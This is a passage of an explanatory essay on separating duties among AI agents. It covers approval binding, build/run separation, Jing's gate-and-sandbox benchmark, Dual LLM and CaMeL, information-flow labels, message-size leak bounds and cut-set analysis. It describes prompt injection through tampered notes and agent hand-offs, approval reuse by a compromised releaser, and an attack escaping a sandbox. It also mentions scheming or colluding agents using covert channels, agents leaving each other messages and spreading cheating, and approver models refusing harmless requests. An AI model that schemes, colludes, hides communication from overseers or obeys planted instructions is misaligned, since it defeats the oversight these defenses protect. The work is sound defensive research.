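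The approver also has to see the real action. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models approve or refuse agents' requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the requesting agent's own description, and 98% when trusted software generated the description from the action itself. When they read the software's description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. So a code reviewer should read the code from storage and treat the writer's summary as a claim to check.

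Checking that the released code matches the approved hash is not enough if an approval can be used more than once. Suppose the reviewer approves version 4.2, and the team later finds a serious flaw and replaces it with 4.3. A compromised releaser could reuse the old approval to publish 4.2 again, and the check would pass because the code still matches its hash.

*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions and includes a proof that each approval of a specific call permits at most one attempt. A failed attempt also uses up the approval, so the releaser must go back to the reviewer after a crash. This is inconvenient but safer, because an action reported as failed may already have had some effect. A related problem arises when an approval is lost in transit, because the agent will ask again. In *ZeroGate* (2026), another system with signed approvals for exact actions,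 a repeated request returns the original approval instead of creating a second one.

### Keeping writing and running apart

The reviewer approves source code, but users install the program built from it, whose bytes are different, so the build needs its own protection. Eisenach and colleagues give L3M a rule borrowed from a computer memory protection that lets a program write to an area of memory or run code from it, but not both. In L3M's staged builds, whoever writes code cannot run it, and an approval between the two stages fixes the exact bytes.

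The simplest version involves one agent and one person. The agent may edit a Makefile, a list of commands for building a program. Before L3M will run it, a person must approve it with a command that no agent can use. L3M records a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Any later edit to these files cancels the approval, and the agent cannot add its own instructions when it starts the build.

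A longer version divides the work between a builder and a runner.

| Stage | Agent | Can read | Network | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of required packages | Yes | A store of downloaded packages |
| Build | Builder | The source code, which is locked during the build | No | The finished program |
| Run | Runner | The finished program | No | One new output folder |

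The builder can edit the source between builds but cannot run the resulting program. The runner can run the program, which its parent agent passes to it by hash, but cannot change the program or its source. If planted text takes over the builder, any malicious program it makes does nothing until someone passes it on. A runner taken over the same way can only run a program that it cannot alter. Once a stage has seen private source code, no later stage regains network access, so a build with a missing package fails instead of reconnecting.

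Eisenach and colleagues point out that building a program can itself run code, because build scripts and compiler extensions execute during the process. The builder can therefore run some of what it writes after all, and only a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, limits what that code can do. A parent that created both builder and runner would also hold the authority of both, like a coordinator that creates all four release agents, so a person should create the builder and runner separately.

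### Jing's benchmark

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much this kind of division achieves. An AI agent acts as planner and proposes actions, a policy gate checks them, an executor carries out those that pass, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, so the approver in this test has no aims of its own and cannot be persuaded.

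The planner can send the gate a command as text or as a structured request with separate fields for the operation, the files and the other details. The gate then allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. Jing assumes that the planner is hostile, either because an outsider controls it or for reasons of its own. Jing also assumes that the planner can propose anything but cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log.

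The benchmark's 313 cases include 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised ones. Another 31 tamper with an action after approval or misuse the approval, and 32 test whether the system refuses to act when part of it is broken. Jing ran the cases on eight versions of the system. The main measure is the share of disguised operations that get through, excluding five that could never have run. The counts here are calculated from Jing's percentages.

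| Version | Attacks that succeed, out of 117 | Rate | Normal tasks refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% | 0 |
| Rule-based gate | 51 | 43.6% | 0 |
| Full role design | 36 | 30.8% | 0 |
| Full design, with a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 36 | 30.8% | 0 |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 6 |

The other three versions are less useful for comparison. One, for example, accepts only structured requests, which left just 18 attacks to try.

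The simple gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the role design stopped 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27. Jing acknowledges that much of the final figure is due to the sandbox. The counts also depend on the order of the defenses, because the sandbox came last and could only stop attacks the gate had missed. When Jing actually ran 88 of the attacks with the sandbox on and then off, the sandbox changed the outcome in 45. A team that gave its agents separate roles but left out the sandbox would get the 30.8% system.

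These figures still understate what the roles contribute, because the disguised operations do not test the approvals. Jing tested those with 31 cases of tampering and misuse. The first version tied an approval to the text of the request and not to the file that would run, so someone could swap the file after approval. Even the full role design blocked only 61.3% of the cases. Having the executor check the file's bytes just before running it raised this to 90.3%. In a live test, two of seven tampering attempts deleted a decoy file before Jing fixed the problem, and none did afterwards. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

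Jing found four faults in the system by running the benchmark and none by reviewing the design. One made part of the system refuse everything, which looked like extra caution in the overall figures. Another caused log entries to vanish when several processes wrote at once, about 10% of them with two processes and 31% with eight. An auditor reading that log would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Locking the file during each write fixed this but made writing about four and a half times slower.

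The sandbox also caused the failures among normal tasks. The raw failure rate was 20.4%, but Jing found that five of the eleven refusals came from an error in how the benchmark represented the sandbox, and corrected the rate to 11.1%. The gate refused no normal tasks, but it permitted work in some folders that the sandbox did not, so a task could pass the gate and then fail. A team could probably remove some of these failures by giving both the same list of folders.

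For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. The disguised operations got past Claude Opus 5 in 89.8% of cases, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra in every case. The models were also inconsistent, each giving the same answer all five times in only about 50% to 70% of cases.

These percentages may overstate how poorly the models would do in use. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission because it assumes that an agent working alone would answer the request itself. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls, and a person might have refused. Jing applies the same assumption to the gate, so the comparison is even-handed, but it describes unattended agents. The models also saw only a sample of the cases. Still, the gap between roughly 90% and 7.7%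 is too large for these differences to explain, and it supports the view that a prompt is a poor boundary.

The 7.7% is partly an estimate. Jing predicted the sandbox's behaviour in the full benchmark and ran 94 of the attacks in a copy of the real system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is largely luck, since the prediction for those same 66 attacks was 3.0%, and none of the five attacks that Jing expected to succeed were among the five that did. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one escaped the sandbox. The real system probably stops most of the attacks, but the exact rate is uncertain, and Jing tested only one machine with one operating system.

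A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is also weak evidence of safety against an opponent that can keep trying. Nine of the 117 attacks succeeded, and a hostile agent needs only one of them. Its failed attempts would appear in the log, so its chances depend on whether anyone reads the log and suspends the agent in time.

Jing excluded collusion from the study, and because the gate was software, the planner had no second agent to collude with. The gate also didn't have to judge the quality of any work, so the benchmark did not test whether a reviewing agent would catch a malicious patch.

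## Limiting what passes from one role to another

Separate roles still have to exchange work, such as the reader's tickets and the writer's changes. Grants and approvals control who may act, but they mostly don't limit what one role may tell another.

These exchanges can leak secrets or pass on hostile instructions. Suppose the writer can read the company's private code but has no internet access, and it asks a research agent to look up an error message. If the question quotes some of the code, the research agent may send that code to a search engine. Hostile instructions can get in when, for example, the reader copies part of a malicious bug report into a ticket. Security engineers call protection against leaks confidentiality and protection against tampering integrity. A measure that improves one may not improve the other. Taking away the writer's internet access, for instance, makes leaks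 harder but does not make the tickets more trustworthy.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes how a program can leak data. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program passing any of that data to the program's owner. Refusing the program access to shared files and other programs closes the obvious routes. But the program may have to send its owner a bill, and it could encode some of the data in the bill. It might also signal through effects that weren't designed for communication, which Lampson called covert channels. Complete isolation would prevent leaks, but few useful programs can work that way.

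Even permitted messages are harder to police when agents write them, because a language model can express the same information in many ways. Software that searches outgoing messages for exact copies of a secret will miss a paraphrase.

Lampson's customer worried about information leaving the program. Prompt injection has since made the information entering it an equally pressing concern, and the first designs for separating language models dealt mainly with inputs.

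### A planner that never reads the page

In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM, which splits an agent into two language models. The privileged model has the tools and takes requests from the user. The quarantined model has no tools and reads emails, web pages and other text that may contain planted instructions. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output. It receives only a name for each result, such as "email-summary-1", and can have the surrounding software show that result to the user.

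Untrusted text therefore never reaches the model that can call tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this guarantee. An injection cannot add a tool call to the plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

The quarantined model can cause a leak just by returning a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has tampered with the notes, it may return a different address, and the agent will then follow the plan and send the document to a stranger. Willison credits researchers at Google DeepMind with pointing out this flaw.

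The design also struggles when the next step depends on what the text says. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version, in which nothing passes back to the privileged model, on 232 software bugs. It fixed none, because the privileged model could not read the bug reports. An unprotected agent using the same model, GPT-5.2, fixed 61.2% but followed planted instructions in 97.0% of cases.

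The Dual LLM does better when the agent can plan its steps in advance. Many tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, can be planned this way. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), planning before reading defeats two-thirds of the attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks, even without any check on where data goes.

### Checking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps the two models and adds the missing check. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value, and according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

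In the example of Bob's document, the address comes from the meeting notes, so it carries their tags. A policy might allow the agent to send documents only to addresses that the user already trusts. The interpreter would then block sending to an unfamiliar address, or prompt the user for approval, regardless of the quarantined model's output.

Like Progent, CaMeL depends on well-written rules and careful approvals, and a false value can still do harm if the policy permits its use.

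CaMeL makes agents more secure, but they complete considerably fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, Hu and colleagues found that an unprotected agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9% of tasks, and 41.5% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of tasks. Part of this drop came from the test setup, which allowed the privileged model three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's developers had reported a completion rate of about 35%.

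*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to a split into narrow roles. It divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under a coordinator. It left CaMeL's policies switched off, so the results mainly measure the effect of separating planning from reading, which is the Dual LLM's contribution. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it.

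All the remaining successful attacks happened at hand-offs between agents. An agent would correctly treat a stranger's text as data, but then include it in a message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Each agent followed its own rules, but the system as a whole was not secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, no system of two or more such agents can guarantee that outsiders will not change its plans if even one tool returns untrusted data.

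Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent plans from the instruction alone, and its program fetches the data later without showing it to the planning model. No attack succeeded against this version. Outside data can still determine which branch of a plan the system follows, but it cannot add a new branch.

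The second channel reduced task completion much less than CaMeL itself did. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinator delegates professional tasks to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and the second channel by another 0.85.

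The release team could use the same two channels, with the reader's ticket passed as data. But the writer would then have to plan a fix without reading the bug description. That might work for routine jobs, such as updating a package to a version named in the ticket, but it would not work for most bugs.

AgentDojo's attack figures are also becoming less informative, because the newest models resist its standard attacks without added defenses. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation for this reason. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale testing in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. CaMeL also remains vulnerable to false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of attacks that planted data rather than instructions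 succeeded against it.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything derived from the data inherits it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents in a system called FIDES, which has separate labels for the two dangers. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or, in a more detailed version, who could have written it.

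When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result has to respect both labels. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only people who may read both documents may read a summary of the two:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

For integrity, the summary's label is instead the union of the two sets. If the sets listed the people who could write to each document, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

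FIDES checks the labels before a tool runs. Its integrity rule permits an action with consequences only if the action depends entirely on trusted data. Its confidentiality rule permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The confidentiality rule limits what a successful prompt injection can leak, but it does not prevent the injection. A team can also apply the rules to parts of an action, such as requiring a trusted recipient for an email but allowing untrusted text in the body.

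The planning model in FIDES sees trusted data directly and gets variable names in place of untrusted data. To learn something about a hidden email, it can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The answer's label records that the only possible values are yes and no. A policy can then let the planner act on the answer, because the email's author can influence the planner by at most one bit through it.

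Labels tend to spread further than they should. Software cannot easily tell which parts of the input a language model used, so the model's output normally inherits every label in that input. An agent that has read one untrusted email may be unable to take any action that requires trust. Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four simulated settings without the rules and 42% with them. FIDES, which hides untrusted data to stop its labels from spreading, completed 50% with the rules. No attack succeeded against either agent when the rules were enforced. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding the data did not stop every attack by itself.

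Some of the failures are unavoidable. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If strangers can edit the file, the integrity rule has to block the task.

More recent results show a similar drop in task completion. In *SPA* (2026), enforcing labels reduced successful AgentDojo attacks from four to none in 949 runs, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of the runs ended because a check rejected the plan, usually for passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. *Sightline* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating which inputs an action depended on and dropping the labels from the others. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, and an integrity rule still stopped all 34 attack actions, though the protection then depends partly on an estimate, which can be wrong.

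Labels also miss some leaks, because FIDES follows data into messages and files but does not track what an agent's choice of actions reveals. If an agent does one thing when a secret is true and another when it is false, an observer can learn the secret without receiving any labelled data. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would cover such choices, but it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent had read something secret. They also leave timing and similar channels out of their analysis and assume that the models are trustworthy. A scheming agent might exploit these gaps. Labels still give a team firm control over data sent directly in messages and files, and Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

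### Answers too simple to contain an instruction

A whole design can be based on FIDES's yes-or-no question. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only four kinds of data to pass from the agent that reads untrusted text to the agent that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of them can express a new instruction in words. The reading agent can still pass along free text, such as the description of a meeting, in a sealed variable whose contents the acting agent never sees.

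Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared them with unprotected versions.

| Agent | What the acting agent learns from untrusted text | Tasks completed, before and after | Attacks that succeed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopper | Scores for how favourable and how relevant the reviews are | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0.0% |
| Meeting scheduler | A list of proposed time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0.0% |
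| Bug fixer | The number of a file and the lines to look at | 49.7%, 14.6% | 94.3%, 0.0% |

The shopper and the scheduler lost nothing because numbers and time slots contained what they needed. The bug fixer lost more than two-thirds of its successes because a line number shows the acting agent where the fault is, but not what the program should have done. The reader and writer in the release team divide their work in almost the same way, so replacing the reader's tickets with line numbers would probably hurt the team's performance just as much.

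Jacob and colleagues did not test their design on AgentDojo. The nearest result comes from Hu and colleagues, who let the reading agent send only very short free text, which a detector screened. With a 200-character limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62.9% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than without protection, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. With a 100-character limit, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of the software bugs, about as many as the unprotected agent.

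Short text clearly preserves more of what a programmer needs, but the protection is weaker because it relies on the observation that strong models rarely fall for short injections. Hu and colleagues do not guarantee that this will always hold. When they designed attacks specifically against their system, 11 of 232 succeeded.

Simple data types do not prevent deception either. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares according to the mood on social media. Someone who floods social media with negative posts can change the agent's decisions without giving it any instructions. Their shopping agent reduces this risk by using the median review score, which works as long as most reviews are honest.

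The types also block instructions better than they prevent leaks of secrets. A whole number of unlimited length can carry as much data as a page of text. To control leaks, a team has to limit how much information can pass, whatever form it takes.

### How much a message can leak

Eisenach and colleagues calculate such a limit for a pair of agents in L3M. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. The researcher can search a few sites for academic papers but cannot read the project. The two communicate only by mail. For example, the private agent might ask about recent advances in a training method, and the researcher would reply with a summary.

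Let S be the private source, M everything the private agent mails to the researcher, and E everything the researcher sends to the outside world. Let Z be the public information the researcher finds. The goal is to limit the mutual information I(S; E | Z), the average number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about S by seeing E.

The researcher has no access to S, so E can depend on S only through M. Once M and Z are known, E reveals nothing more about S, which means that I(S; E | M, Z) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to write the information that M and E together contain about S:

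I(S; M | Z) + I(S; E | M, Z) = I(S; E | Z) + I(S; M | E, Z).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that I(S; E | Z) is at most I(S; M | Z). This is the data-processing inequality, according to which no amount of work on a message can add information about its source. A message also cannot carry more information than its own entropy, H, and a message of k bytes has an entropy of at most 8k bits. Together these steps give

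I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The researcher can send any amount of data without raising this limit. If one agent had both the source and network access, every byte it sent could leak information.

The derivation does not assume that either agent is honest, so it applies even if an outsider controls the private agent, or if both agents are scheming and have agreed on a code in advance. The first of the two conditions it needs is that M has a fixed length. If the private agent can choose between a long message and a short one, the length carries information, so the system has to pad every message to the same size.

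The other condition is that M must include every route from the private agent to the researcher. These routes include shared files, the number and timing of messages, and anything else that one agent can affect and the other can observe. The agents at OpenAI that left messages for one another in a package service had such a route. Shared records can also spread cheating. Separate grants make this condition easier to meet but do not prove that a system meets it. L3M does not yet enforce the limit.

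Suppose each message is limited to 200 bytes, or about 35 words of English. One message can then carry up to 1,600 bits, and ten can carry up to 16,000 in total. If the private source takes up 50 megabytes, or 400 million bits, a single message can reveal at most one part in 250,000. An outsider who wanted a complete copy would need a very large number of messages, which a person or a program might notice.

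Limiting message size does almost nothing to protect short secrets. Many systems use 128-bit keys, which take up 16 bytes, so one 200-byte message can hold twelve. A limit low enough to protect even one key would leave too little space for most questions. Some secrets are even shorter. For example, revealing whether a company plans to buy a rival takes only one bit. The team should therefore keep keys and similar secrets away from the private agent, as it does when the signing software holds the release key.

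If the researcher can anticipate what the private agent will need, the messages can be much smaller. The researcher prepares a numbered list of options, and the private agent replies with a number. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, which is one byte for 256 options, but sixteen such choices could together carry a 128-bit key.

Eisenach and colleagues have also designed, but not built, a way to keep count across a whole system. For each kind of private data, such as payroll records, the software would add up how many bytes an agent had read and how many it had sent since first reading any. The leak can be no larger than the smaller total:

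leak ≤ min(bytes read, bytes sent).

An agent that has read 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 bytes of that data, even though it has sent 100 bytes in total. The software has to count the data as the agent reads it, because once a model has rewritten the data, nobody can tell which parts of the output contain it.

None of this restricts what comes back. The researcher's summary may include text from a hostile web page that could mislead the private agent. Leaks would still be limited, because everything the private agent sends out has to go through the same small messages. But the private agent might do its own work badly or damage the files it is allowed to change.

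### A reader with three possible answers

Designers can use the same arithmetic to limit what a role receives. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A small program fetches each report and gives it to a new, quarantined agent that has no network access and none of the project's files. The program asks the quarantined agent one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a particular component. It accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear" and converts anything else, including a crash or a late reply, to "unclear". Only the resulting answer reaches the sorting agent, and the quarantined agent then shuts down.

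A planted instruction may take complete control of the quarantined reader, but the reader has nothing to misuse. The report's author can affect the sorting agent only by changing which of the three words it receives, so each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.585) bits of outside influence. This limit holds only if the sorting agent never opens the report itself and, as with the private agent's messages, learns nothing more from other features of the exchange, such as its timing.

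The influence adds up over many reports. A thousand answers can carry about 1,585 bits, almost as much as one 200-byte message. They are still much safer than a 200-byte message from a stranger, because the sorting agent sees only separate verdicts and no text that could contain instructions. But someone who files hundreds of false reports could shift the team's priorities, and individually harmless answers may combine into something harmful.

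Limiting how much information a role can pass on also does not ensure that its answer is correct. If the quarantined reader wrongly answers "no", a real fault stays in the program. The number of bits measures how many alternatives an outsider can choose between, not how much depends on the choice. For example, the reviewer's verdict on a release is a single bit, but it decides whether malicious code reaches every user.

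The team therefore has to consider what would happen if each possible answer were false. A false "yes" from the quarantined reader might waste an hour of the writer's time, which the team can probably accept. A false "no" could hide a serious security flaw, so the team might have a person review a sample of the rejected reports. If ordinary software can check the answer, such as whether a component still passes its tests, the team can run that check and rely less on the reader.

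## Harm assembled from steps that are each permitted

A team can give every agent a narrow role and limit every message, and the roles can still together do something nobody authorised. Suppose the release team keeps a private list of unfixed security flaws beside its code. The writer may read the list because it has to fix the flaws. It may also comment on a ticket to ask about an unclear bug report, and the reader may forward the question to the person who reported the bug. Each permission is sensible, but together they let the list pass from the writer, through the reader, to someone outside the team. Auditing one role at a time would miss this, because the writer cannot contact anyone outside and the reader cannot open the list.

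### Tracing what the roles can do together

To find such routes, the team can draw a graph in which each role and data store is a point, and an arrow shows that something can pass from one point to another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) offers a formal model that could serve as a checklist. It covers the agents, their tools and memories, the outside knowledge they can retrieve and the messages between them.

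The team also has to make assumptions about how each role behaves when it is working properly, since an honest role can pass on something harmful. The reader has never seen the list of flaws, so it will not recognise part of the list in a comment. An honest writer may well answer a ticket that asks which known flaws affect the login page. The reviewer examines every proposed change, so the team can assume that an honest reviewer would refuse one that copies the list into the program. These assumptions give four rules.

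| If this has happened | This can follow |
|---|---|
| The writer has failed | Part of the list enters a comment or a proposed change |
| The reader has failed | A false ticket leads an honest writer to do the same |
| A comment contains part of the list | The reader sends it to an outsider |
| A proposed change contains part of the list, and the reviewer has failed | Users receive it inside a signed release |

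To test a group of roles, the team assumes that all of them have failed and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. If the list reaches an outsider, the group can cause the leak. Four roles form only 16 groups, including the empty one, so a computer can test them all and pick out the minimal cut sets.

Let W, R and V stand for the failure of the writer, reader and reviewer. The releaser plays no part, because the signing software accepts only approved code. The list leaks if

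(W or R) or ((W or R) and V),

which simplifies to W or R. The minimal cut sets are therefore {writer} and {reader}, so either role can cause the leak alone.

Now suppose the team removes one hand-off, so that the reader no longer sees the writer's comments. The third rule disappears, and a leak requires

(W or R) and V = (W and V) or (R and V).

The minimal cut sets become {writer, reviewer} and {reader, reviewer}. No single role can leak the list any more, but the writer can no longer ask what an unclear report means.

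The same reasoning applies to a malicious release. If a false ticket can trick an honest writer into weakening the code, the minimal cut sets for that harm include {reader, reviewer} as well as {writer, reviewer}. An analyst who assumed that honest roles are never fooled would miss {reader, reviewer}.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, ran a similar analysis on three real coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and worked out the smallest groups of people and models that could bring each one about. In Codex's two approval modes, the agent could cause 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with a reviewer's help. That makes an average of

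(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47

participants per achievable outcome. In Full Access mode the agent could cause all 599 alone. The name suggests that the mode lets the system do more, but it mostly removes the second participant.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's usual way of editing files but still lets it run commands, so the agent could cause the same 537 outcomes on its own as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which cut the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

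Chen and colleagues also found that extra agents often add no separation. A helper that inherits its parent's permissions can cause the same outcomes on its own, so adding it creates more cut sets without making them larger. Their figures are best cases, since a route they missed could require fewer participants. They also count a careless reviewer the same as a careful one.

### When permissions can change

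The release team's graph is easy to check because its permissions stay fixed. Checking is much harder if roles can grant permissions or create new agents.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something they might use, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A command to change the table first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before.

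Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses a table of permissions to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can in principle run any program. Each memory cell has a row in the table, and the rights record the cell's symbol and the machine's current state. Commands reproduce the machine's moves and add a row when it needs more memory. A certain right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

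The result still allows proofs about particular systems, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. One example is L3M's proof that authority stays bounded down a tree of agents. If no command can create new rows or columns, an algorithm can always answer the safety question, although it may take impractically long for a large system. The question is also decidable when each command makes only one change, but that limit rules out ordinary operations such as creating a file and recording its owner in a single command. A team that fixes its roles and grants before work starts avoids most of this difficulty.

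Computer scientists developed the take-grant model in response, and it is decidable because it allows permissions to spread in only a few ways. It represents programs and files as points in a graph and permissions as arrows between them. A program with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Programs can also create new points and give up rights. Suppose a coordinating agent has a take right over the writer and a grant right over the reader. It can take the writer's permission to edit the code and grant it to the reader. Both steps follow the rules, but the reader now has a permission that the design was meant to deny it.

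When every point in the graph is an active program, a program can eventually acquire a right if and only if some program already holds it and a path of take or grant arrows connects the two. The arrows may point either way, because cooperating programs can pass rights backwards through something they create. A similar condition covers graphs that also contain passive objects such as files. Both conditions can be checked in time proportional to the size of the graph.

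In *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Snyder (1980) showed how to find the smallest number of programs that must act for a right to spread. The method links programs that can exchange rights directly, then counts the programs on the shortest path between one that can reach the right's current holder and one that can reach the recipient. In the coordinator example that number is one, so {coordinator} is a minimal cut set.

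The model is coarse, since a program that can pass on one of its rights can pass on all of them, but a doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, found that an extended version can uncover flaws in existing systems. A bigger limitation for agents is that the model tracks permissions, and the flaw list can leak without any change in anyone's permissions. A team that uses the model still needs to add arrows for information and persuasion.

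### Why approving each step is not enough

A reachability check shows what could happen, but the enforcement layer still has to decide when to step in, and it may not be able to do that by judging one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways permitted actions can break a policy.

In the simpler case, the actions add up, as when an assistant shares calendar details that are each acceptable to disclose but together exceed what the user agreed to. Without a guard, an agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. When the guard instead kept a running total and enforced a limit on the whole workflow, no run exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even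 without a guard.

The harder case is visible only when someone compares different runs. Suppose an assistant may reveal when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview at that time instead, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, but anyone who knows the pattern can work out from the offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

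Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind, however intelligent the guard is. Each run would be acceptable on its own, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm.

They also tested nine language models as guards, with 30 trials each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the leaking run, and the ninth blocked it three times. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times. Most of the models could therefore recognise the problem but lacked the information to do so when they judged single actions. The leak isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none in 80 runs of a scheduling test.

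A similar problem arises when someone splits a harmful request into innocent questions. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) shows that the same question can appear in a harmless conversation and in one where the answer completes something dangerous. A model given only the current question, or a fixed number of recent ones, cannot in general distinguish the two.

### Rules that depend on history

Financial firms had a version of this problem long before AI agents. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its rival. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the firms' practice into rules that software can enforce. The system groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same class. An analyst may begin with any company, but after opening Oil Company A's files can no longer open Oil Company B's. The analyst can still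 open a bank's files because the bank competes with neither. The system records who has opened which files and checks that record when each new request arrives.

This reading rule still lets information pass between competitors indirectly. For example, one analyst works for Oil Company A and a bank, while another works for Oil Company B and the same bank. The first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, and the second reads them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that analysts may write to a company's files only if they cannot read any other company's confidential files.

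A similar rule would stop the leak of unfixed flaws. Because the writer can read the list, the rule would bar it from writing any comments that the reader sees, including harmless ones. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, considered the original write rule very restrictive and proposed letting the conflicts change, so that new walls are added as information moves.

Brewer and Nash tied the access history to the person, as dynamic separation of duties does, so that an analyst could not open rivals' files by using two different programs. For AI agents, the history has to follow the information, including any saved notes that a team gives to a fresh copy of the model. A copy without those notes can start with a clean record, which a human analyst cannot do. The policy needs at least as many separate users as there are companies in the largest group of competitors, so five competing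 clients require at least five analysts. Five analysts are a large expense for a bank, but five separate agents are probably a small one for a company that runs them.

The same problem arises when databases release statistics. Suppose a company reveals average salaries only for groups of at least five people. Ten employees, including Ann, earn an average of $50,000, or $500,000 in total. The nine others earn an average of $49,000, or $441,000 in total. Both averages satisfy the rule, but subtracting one total from the other shows that Ann earns $59,000. To prevent this, the database has to compare each question with earlier ones. It can also add random error to its answers and limit how much they reveal in total. If two agents ask one question each and then share the answers, keeping a separate history or limit for each agent will not protect Ann.

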